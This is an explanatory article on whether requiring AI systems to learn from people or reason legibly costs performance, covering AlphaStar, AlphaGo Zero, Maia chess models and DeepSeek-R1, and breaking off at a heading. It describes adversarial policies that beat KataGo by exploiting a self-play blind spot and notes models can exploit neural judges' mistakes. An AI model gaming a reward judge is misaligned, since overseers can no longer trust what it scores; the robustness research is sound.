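# Human-like reasoning constraints and peak AI performance

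## What a human-like constraint is and why it might cost performance

A human-like constraint on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any requirement that the system learn from human examples, reason in human language or human steps, or produce work that a person can follow. Most current AI systems have at least one such constraint. Researchers disagree about whether having to proceed as people do makes a system weaker than one that can develop its own methods.

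Suppose two teams each train a program to solve algebra problems. One team collects a hundred thousand worked solutions by teachers and trains its program to write solutions like them. The other team supplies only the problems and a short routine that compares the program's final answer with the correct one. This second program can use any method, including one that no teacher uses. It may also make little progress for a very long time, because at the start nearly everything it tries is wrong and the routine gives it nothing to learn from. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a lecture in which David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, drew a similar contrast. He compared today's AI to a student cramming for an exam, and the AI he wants to a baby exploring its world. Machine-native learning is like the baby's, in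 that the system learns from measured results and isn't required to proceed as people do.

### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It passes input numbers through layers of simple arithmetic to produce output numbers. Training adjusts the weights to improve the output by some measure. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time, adding each one to the input for the next. To produce each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers. These lists are the network's internal state, and a person can't tell what they mean just by looking at them.

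Engineers can train a network by imitation, showing it what a person did and adjusting its weights to make the same action more likely. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earned reward more likely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, compares this to operant conditioning in psychology. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a won game or a correct answer. A process reward goes to each intermediate step that a judge considers correct.

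A chain of thought is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before answering. The model reads its own tokens back, so later computation can use whatever it has written, much as a child doing long addition uses the digits they have carried.

### Four constraints that often travel together

People who talk about making AI "think like a human" may have any of these in mind:

- Learning from human examples. Developers train the system on recorded human games, proofs or prose. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from no human games at all, is the famous case of doing without.
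- Reasoning in readable language. Developers require the working to be in, say, fluent English. The training of the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero included no reward for readable prose.
- Writing the steps out at all. A network can do its intermediate work in its internal state and emit only an answer. A requirement to write the steps pushes that work through tokens.
- Being checkable by someone weaker. A person, or a less capable model, must be able to follow the finished work and spot its errors. How well they can do so is its legibility.

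A system can meet one of these and fail another. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Software can check every line of AlphaProof's output, but the paper describes its way of proving theorems as "quite different to human mathematicians". So AlphaProof had human examples and checkable work without human-like reasoning. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a puzzle-solving program with no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that explain a puzzle, and a person can read all of its reasoning, though it did not learn that reasoning by copying anyone's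 worked solutions.

Writing out the steps gives a model far more computation to work with than answering immediately. It is a constraint only in comparison with a model that does the same amount of computation internally.

### The case for a cost

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument against building human ways of thinking into machines. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that recurs across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This improves the program at first and satisfies the researchers, but later "it plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and a method that relies on large-scale search and learning overtakes the program.

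His explanation is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially, but a researcher planning a project of a few years treats the available computation as roughly fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the only way to get ahead. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

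These cases are suggestive but uncontrolled. The winning chess program had special hardware as well as a different philosophy. The modern vision networks that Sutton cites also keep some structure from their designers, notably convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Sutton writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that they do in practice because researchers have limited time and become attached to their approach. That is a claim about how research goes, and it doesn't establish that a given machine would do better if its developers removed the human knowledge built into it.

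The essay Sutton wrote with Silver six years later goes further and applies directly to reasoning. They give several reasons to expect human-like constraints to limit a system, some stronger than others.

They first argue that a system trained to imitate people can reproduce what people know, but a theorem that nobody has proved is not in its training set. They add that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Their second argument concerns reward. If an expert scores a proposed action before anyone sees its consequences, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling" and propose rewards that come from the environment, such as exam results for a teaching system or measured tensile strength for one that designs materials. A person can still supply such a reward, for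 example by reporting whether a cake tasted good, but not by judging the recipe alone.

Silver and Sutton strongly doubt that human language is the best medium of thought for a universal computer, which is a device that can carry out any algorithm. A language model with a chain of thought is one in principle, since it can keep adding tokens to its own input, but a universal computer can still be slow. Silver and Sutton expect more efficient mechanisms in symbolic or continuous computation, which a system could discover by learning how to think from experience. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while an internal state of 4,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits. A network may not use all that capacity, but each token it writes can pass on only a small fraction of what the state can hold.

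They also worry that a system trained on human reasoning would inherit human errors. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. This is a good argument for testing ideas against the world, but a weaker one against human language. Physicists got from Newton to quantum mechanics by running experiments, and they thought in human language and mathematics throughout.

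Both men have companies pursuing this view. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round and, Kahn reports, is committed to reaching superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

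### The subset argument and its limit

Underneath all this is a short piece of mathematics that seems to settle the matter. Let S be the set of all strategies a system could follow, and H the set of human-like ones. Every human-like strategy is a strategy, so H is a subset of S. Write V(s) for the score of strategy s. Then

max V(s) over all s in H ≤ max V(s) over all s in S.

The best strategy in H is also in S, so the best strategy in S scores at least as well. Adding a constraint therefore can't raise the best possible score, and it lowers that score unless some optimal strategy is already human-like.

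The inequality is true of the best strategies that exist. Training produces the best strategy found in a finite number of tries, which can be very different from the best one that exists, as a made-up example shows.

Let S contain a million strategies. One of them scores 100, and no human would think of it. Ten score 90. All the others score 40. Let H contain 1,000 strategies, including all ten of the 90s, because human experience has already thrown out most of the rubbish. Each search draws strategies at random without repeats and keeps the best one. The average results are:

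| Strategies tried | Best found, searching all of S | Best found, searching only H |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40.3 | 90.0 |
| 100,000 | 75.3 | 90.0 |
| 241,000 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 90.0 |

(The search of H runs out of strategies after 1,000 tries, and stays at 90 from then on.)

With 500 tries, the free search has a one in 2,000 chance of finding the best strategy and nearly always scores 40, while the constrained search almost always finds a strategy that scores 90. The two searches do equally well at about 241,000 tries, and beyond that the constraint lowers the score by up to ten points. The subset argument describes only the bottom row of the table. Read from top to bottom, the whole table shows the pattern in Sutton's history, in which human knowledge helps a program while computation is scarce but holds it back once computation is plentiful.

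The results in the table also depend on H being a good choice. If human habit had led to a set of 1,000 strategies that all score 40, the constrained search would never score above 40.

Real training makes small changes to a strategy and keeps those that help, which is usually far more efficient than drawing strategies at random. But if every small change to a mediocre strategy makes it worse, the system keeps that strategy, even if a larger change would lead to a much better one.

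How far down the table a project can get depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. A program can play millions of board games overnight. The particle physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Harris quotes, expects reinforcement learning to do well where experiments are fast and essentially free, but notes that anything involving a physical system takes time and money. His colleague Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad gave the example of steering protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where a learner that got it wrong would melt the beam pipe.

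### The case for human guidance

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and command armies in real time, shows how reinforcement learning can trap a program in a weaker strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar played it at Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) count about 10^26 possible choices at each step and thousands of steps in a game. They describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units when aircraft might be better. If it builds aircraft but handles them clumsily, it loses more often than before, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are good, it would have to take thousands of correct actions in a row by chance.

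Learning from human games made AlphaStar a much stronger player. In a simplified setting, with one map and one match-up, Vinyals and colleagues varied how much AlphaStar used human play and measured its Elo rating. A higher rating means a stronger player, and a program that never acts is rated 0. With no human data, AlphaStar reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Imitating human games, with no reinforcement learning, gave 936. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator gave 1,020. Adding a penalty for drifting away from human play raised the rating to 1,400, and also rewarding the program for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540.

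The penalty's continuing pull towards human behaviour added 380 points, which is surprising because human examples might be expected to help at the start and then get in the way. The team's explanation is that the penalty kept a wide variety of sensible strategies in play, so the program went on exploring them. The experiment had a fixed budget of ten billion steps, so it does not show what the program without human data would have found with a thousand times as many.

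The same paper contains a clearer demonstration of what the subset argument misses. DeepMind capped the number of actions AlphaStar could take per minute, to keep it comparable with human players. A program with a higher cap can do everything that one with a lower cap can, since it can still act slowly. Yet raising the cap made the trained program worse. Vinyals, Silver and colleagues call this surprising, and suggest that the faster program learned to refine small-scale manoeuvres at the expense of learning a broader range of strategies.

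Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, gives a similar result, except that success depended on which human behaviour the program imitated. Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a program to play through the ordinary keyboard and mouse, and report that most simple tasks were nearly impossible to learn this way by reinforcement learning from scratch. Their program first imitated 70,000 hours of video of people playing. After reinforcement learning, it obtained diamonds in 20% of episodes and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2%, according to *Interpretability in Action* (2024). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning failed when it began from the program trained on the full range of human play, which did not learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. It succeeded from a version trained on only the first minutes of human games,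 when players reliably make crafting tables and simple tools. As Sutton would have predicted, a later system, DreamerV3, learned to find diamonds without human videos, although with simpler controls.

Developers of language models rely on human text in much the same way. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, calls training on internet documents "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing before reinforcement learning. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this view to Sutton, arguing that a model trained on human text gets some answers right, and that reward can't teach a system anything until it sometimes succeeds. Sutton conceded that there is never any reason why starting from human knowledge "has to be bad", but said that in practice it always had been. He was also unsure how to classify language models, which use both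 enormous computation and enormous amounts of human knowledge.

His main objection in that interview is to imitation that can't be checked, which is narrower than the slogan suggests. He says knowledge from people can serve as a starting point if there is a fact of the matter to check it against. In his view, pure imitation has no such check, because the right thing to say is whatever the person said. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides the check. AlphaStar meets his condition because wins and losses could correct what it had learned from human games. The disagreement is therefore less about whether to use human material than about whether measured results can override it.

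The remaining argument for human-like constraints concerns errors. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time. It will get all 20 right in only 36% of attempts. An outcome reward shows that an attempt failed, but not where. If the steps are readable, a checker can find the bad one, and if checking repairs half of all mistakes, the success rate rises to 60%. This gain depends on faithfulness, which means that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. It also depends on the checker rejecting steps because they are wrong, not because they look odd. Rejecting correct steps that look odd recreates the ceiling that Silver and Sutton complain about, and the two kinds of rejection can feel the same to the checker. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

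Readable programs can also be cheap to run. AlexNot, one such program, solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, higher than either alone. On its own, AlexNot had a much lower peak score than its neural rivals, but it differs from them in nearly every respect, so the gap doesn't show how much readability lowers performance.

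### What a fair test needs

To measure how much a constraint lowers performance, an experimenter has to start both versions from the same model, give them the same data and computation, and change only the constraint. When the constraint is learning from human examples, the data cannot be identical because the examples are themselves data, but the experimenter can still hold everything else fixed and count the computation used for imitation. AlphaStar's comparison comes close to this. It varied the use of human data while keeping the game, map and amount of reinforcement learning the same, although the versions that used human games got an extra round of training on them.

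A developer may remove human-written solutions from the last stage of a language model's training and describe the result as free of human examples, even though the model was already trained on a large part of the internet. Such an experiment measures the effect of additional human data, and provides little evidence about a system trained without any.

The score has to come from the task itself. If human judges grade the results by eye, they may favor the version that looks familiar, so the scoring itself rewards the constraint being tested. The comparison also has to be made at more than one number of tries. In the example above, the constraint raises the score by 15 points at 100,000 tries but lowers it by ten at a million.

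## Learning Go with and without human games

The board game Go is a good test of what human examples are worth, because Google DeepMind built very strong programs both with and without them. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board than the opponent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170, with roughly 250 possible moves each turn, so no computer can examine every line of play.

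### AlphaGo and move 37

DeepMind first trained the original AlphaGo to imitate people. Its policy network, which gives a probability to each possible move, learned from 30 million positions from expert games. The program then played against itself, and reinforcement learning made winning moves more likely. A second network, the value network, learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position. In a match, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a tree search through possible sequences of moves and replies. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

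On the famous 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Players had long learned that this gives away too much territory along the side, and the commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human expert would have played there about one time in 10,000, but its search selected the move anyway, and it won the game.

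AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played move 37, though people sometimes cite the move as proof of what a machine can find when it isn't made to copy humans. The estimate of one in 10,000 came from its training on expert games, and AlphaGo chose the move despite that estimate because its search rated the resulting positions as good. Imitation gave AlphaGo a starting point, and self-play and search allowed it to correct what it had copied, which is the kind of check Sutton asks for.

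### Learning from random play

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and learned only by playing itself. A single network does the work of both the policy and value networks, and training repeats this loop:

1. The network takes in the board and produces a probability p for every move and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). At the start these numbers are meaningless.
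2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, gets the network's value for that position, and updates the average value of every move along the way.
3. The program plays a move. Early in the game it chooses in proportion to how often the search tried each one, and later it simply plays the most-tried move.
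4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which gives a result z of +1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's proportions, and its values move closer to the actual results.
6. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

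Q + c · P · √(total tries) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has not tried much. In step 5, training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where π is the share of the search's tries that went to each move.

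Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 5%. The search starts with A, but the positions after A turn out badly, so it spends more and more time on B. By the end it has tried A 400 times, B 1,000 times and everything else 200 times. The training target for this position is therefore 25% for A and 62.5% for B. After training, the network will give B a higher probability, so the search will try B sooner and the same 1,600 simulations can look further ahead from B.

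Self-play also avoids the problem of never receiving a reward. When two beginners play each other, one of them has to win, so even the first random games provide a reward to learn from. AlphaStar, which made almost no progress without human games, faced far more possible actions at each step and had no tree search to improve its initial choices. Silver and his team also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that AlphaGo Zero would occasionally try moves to which its network gave low probabilities.

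Tree search speeds up this kind of training, but a program can learn Go without it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that started from random play and used no search during training. After five months on seven graphics processors, it played at roughly the level of AlphaGo.

### The same network trained on human games

To see what self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server. When tested on professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, and the self-taught network did so 49.0% of the time. The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

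The evidence is inconsistent on a second kind of prediction, who would win a professional game. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at this, but in the paper's error table the self-taught network has the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207.

This experiment compares pure imitation with pure self-play, since the human-trained network got no reinforcement learning at all. AlphaGo and its successors show what happens when a program has both. The team rated them in a tournament with five seconds per move:

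| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | No | 3,055 |

After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, but the use of human games was only one of many differences between the two programs. When the team trained the old and new network designs on the same data, a newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. A 1,200-point lead alone would be enough to win about 999 games in 1,000.

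AlphaGo Master is a much better comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with training on human games. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, which is about what its 327-point rating lead predicts. That lead doesn't measure the harm done by human games alone, because Master also kept hand-designed descriptions of the board from the older program.

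The paper provides strong evidence that a Go program can become the best in the world without human games, and weaker evidence that human games hold a program back. Silver and colleagues estimate that training without human games took only a few hours longer, so the benefit of using them was small.

### Corner sequences

A joseki is a standard sequence of corner moves that Go players have refined over generations. AlphaGo Zero discovered five common professional joseki during its training. At 10 hours it preferred a weak corner move. By 47 hours its most frequent sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals also play this invasion, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a new variation. By the end of training it preferred several variations that professionals had not known.

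The rest of its play developed in roughly the order a human's does. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and which groups can survive. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that this progression reminds human players of discovering the same sequences themselves.

AlphaGo Zero arrived at the same joseki without human examples, which suggests that they are good Go and not just a human habit. The larger version, trained for 40 days, matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the three-day version, which matched them 49.0% of the time. Human strategy in Go was evidently close to very strong play, and the program found improvements that differed only slightly from it.

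AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, which are chains of threatened captures that zigzag across the board. People learn them in their first lessons and can see, without playing out every move, that the same short pattern will repeat until it runs into another stone or the edge. AlphaGo Zero's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which probably makes such a long pattern hard to learn.

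### The reverse experiment in chess

DeepMind later applied almost the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero always generates its games with the newest network and skips the 400-game test, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Researchers later taught concepts from AlphaZero to chess grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero.

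The Maia project instead trained a similar kind of network on the games of ordinary players on the chess website Lichess, to predict the move a person would make, good or bad. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) presents nine versions, for players rated from 1100 to 1900. Even the least accurate pairing, the 1900 version predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, was right 46% of the time. That equals the best result of any version of Leela or Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, at any human level. The developers left out tree search because it made Maia worse at predicting human moves, even though it makes a program play better.

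The newest version, Maia-3, predicted 57.1% of moves in nearly 900,000 positions from fast online games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). No program could get close to 100%, since weaker players are inconsistent, and accuracy at low and middle ratings seems to level off at around 50%. Maia also shares some human biases. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that it markedly prefers captures and checks to quieter moves.

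Monroe and colleagues trained a network of the same general design on games that Leela had played against itself. The network reached a rating of 2,466 without search and added over 100 points to the full Leela program. Versions of Leela with such networks won three computer tournaments that included Stockfish. Maia-3 didn't play in these tests, so they don't show how many rating points a network loses by imitating people. That loss is deliberate, since a perfect Maia-3 set to a rating of 1200 would play like a person rated 1200 and make the same blunders.

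Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". They have shown that one architecture can serve both, but the network that predicts human moves and the network that beats Stockfish have different weights because they learned from different games. Even the developers of Stockfish, which began with hand-written rules for judging positions, now train its networks on over 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated.

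A network that imitates weak players may still encode more chess knowledge than it uses to choose moves. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which takes the player's rating as an input. The study collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at a higher one. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating.

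Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move, with a separate copy for each concept. In the lowest rating band, Maia-2's rate of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They had chosen positions that Maia-2 already solves at its highest setting, so the retraining recovered a good human's play, not Leela's. Still, most of the gap between Maia-2's weak and strong play on these positions came from how the last layer used information already in the internal state.

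Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, started instead with a Leela network that had learned chess from engine play. They froze it and used human games to train an add-on that steers it with written instructions, such as a player's rating or a choice of opening. The combination predicted human moves about as well as programs designed for the purpose, so what the network had learned from engine play was evidently useful for predicting people too.

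### What Go provides

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so its search could work out what position would follow any move. It could also do this very quickly. In its first three days of training, it played 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. At 200 moves a game, that comes to about 1.6 trillion simulations. If each one had taken a second of laboratory time, the training would have lasted about 50,000 years. The rules also determine the winner of every finished game beyond dispute.

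DeepMind later relaxed the first of these conditions with MuZero, which learned to play without being given the rules. It still needed a very large number of games and a clear result at the end of each. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply that result. A program that gives medical advice gets no comparably clear result, because the outcome may take years to appear and depends on much more than the advice.

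### Blind spots

Even in Go, beating a copy of yourself is a limited test. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. This attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, even though it loses to amateurs.

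The attacker wins by luring KataGo into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones is in danger. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time and loses the whole ring. An amateur can easily learn to avoid this trap. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Self-play is a plausible explanation. If both sides have the same blind spot, neither exploits it, so the program never loses a game that would teach it to correct the flaw.

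Researchers have tried several repairs. KataGo's developer added examples of the dangerous positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of them beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. That attacker's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the same research group. Another attacker then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games with KataGo running 65,536 simulations.

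Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender still lost 42% of its games to the final attacker at 65,536 simulations. The training gave some protection, since a separate attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it lost 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two network types that falls for the original attack much less often, but Tseng's team notes that such a hybrid remains vulnerable. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, they consider self-play a likely cause.

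It's less clear that human games would have prevented this mistake. Neither team attacked two copies of a program that differed only in whether they had learned from human games. Ordinary games may also contain few of these rings, since a competent player would see the danger coming. People helped KataGo more directly by making examples of the mistake by hand. It learned to handle those examples but didn't learn the general idea, which a person can explain to a novice.

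## DeepSeek-R1 and the reward for readable reasoning

Software can quickly check a language model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, just as it can check who won a game of Go. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that had learned from such results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write its reasoning in any style, while DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason in a style that people can read.

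Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argue that if a model has to copy human thought, its human examples cap its performance and keep it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". They also avoid human solutions because people often leave out the reflection and checking. A textbook solution shows only the steps that worked, so a model that copies textbooks gets little practice at noticing its own mistakes. That is a good argument against tidy solutions, but not against human thinking, since people do check their work even when they don't write it down.

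### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly in English and Chinese. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples next. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that stage and went straight to reinforcement learning. A short instruction told the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. Each training step went like this:

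1. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each of 32 questions.
2. Software gave an answer 1 point if its final result was correct and 0 if not. For programming problems, it ran the code on a set of tests. A format reward went to answers that put the reasoning between the markers.
3. The software compared each answer's reward with the others in its group of 16.
4. Training made the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely, and those of worse-than-average answers less likely.

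The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek also decided against using neural networks as judges, including judges of individual steps, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives an answer with reward r the score

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose a group has four answers, all with the markers in place, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. Two answers are correct, one entirely in English and the other switching to Chinese partway through. The other two are wrong and entirely in English. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The mixed-language answer gets the same score as the correct English one.

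If only one of the four had been correct, it would have scored +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been correct or all four wrong, every reward would have equaled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

GRPO also limits the size of each update and, much as in AlphaStar's training, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could drift much further from the original model.

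Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common result from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" went from almost absent to common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point, so some of the extra reflection may have been possible only because of the higher limit.

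But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. The worked example shows why training did nothing to stop this.

### Making the reasoning readable

To train R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and first had it imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The examples came from R1-Zero's own correct answers rather than from human solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of these answers in a natural, conversational style. A language model then used those rewrites as a guide for rewriting more, with instructions to translate the reasoning into the language of the question, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues write that they did this mainly to make a better product. Users like reasoning in the first person, so R1 often uses "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun at all. The team also warns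 that this style may lead users to trust the model too much.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

If English is the target language and 60% of the words in the mixed answer above are English, the four rewards become 2, 1.6, 1 and 1. The scores are then +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Training still encourages the mixed answer, but gives three times as much credit to the correct answer in English. The formula can also work against accuracy, because a correct answer with no English words in its reasoning would earn 1 point, the same as a wrong answer entirely in English.

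DeepSeek tested the language reward with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. The test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion weights trained to imitate R1's outputs. The reward kept the model's language consistent during training, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more. The two runs had comparable accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, but the run with the reward was slightly less accurate on a coding benchmark.

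This test is fair in that only the reward changed, but people often cite it for more than it found. In a model about a hundredth the size of R1, the team found no clear loss in mathematics and a loss in coding that it describes only as slight. The reward also measures only one part of legibility, since a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow.

### From R1-Zero to R1

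DeepSeek also tested the large model after each stage of training. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a programming competition site that rates its participants.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1,444 |
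| R1-Dev1 | V3-Base imitates the readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 |
| R1-Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1,687 |
| R1-Dev3 | V3-Base imitates 800,000 examples, many of them from Dev2 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 1,746 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus more reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

Whether readability appears to have reduced performance depends on the benchmark. R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, which is about half a question on a 30-question exam, but more than nine points lower on CNMO. On the programming benchmarks, R1 scored much higher.

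None of these differences isolates the effect of readability, because every stage changed several things at once. R1 learned from about 200,000 examples unrelated to mathematical reasoning, such as writing and translation, and from extra programming data. R1-Zero's training used 101,000 hours of processor time and R1's used 41,000, though R1 also benefited from R1-Zero's training through the rewritten examples. Dev1 had no reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues attribute its large drop to the small number of examples, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a penalty for human-style reasoning. To measure how readability affected performance, DeepSeek would have had to put a second copy of V3-Base through the same stages without the readable style or the language reward.

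V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME before R1-Zero's training began. Dev1, which is V3-Base trained only to imitate a few thousand rewritten R1-Zero solutions, scored 59.0%. So rewriting the solutions as readable prose evidently preserved a large part of what R1-Zero had learned.

### Human text in the starting model

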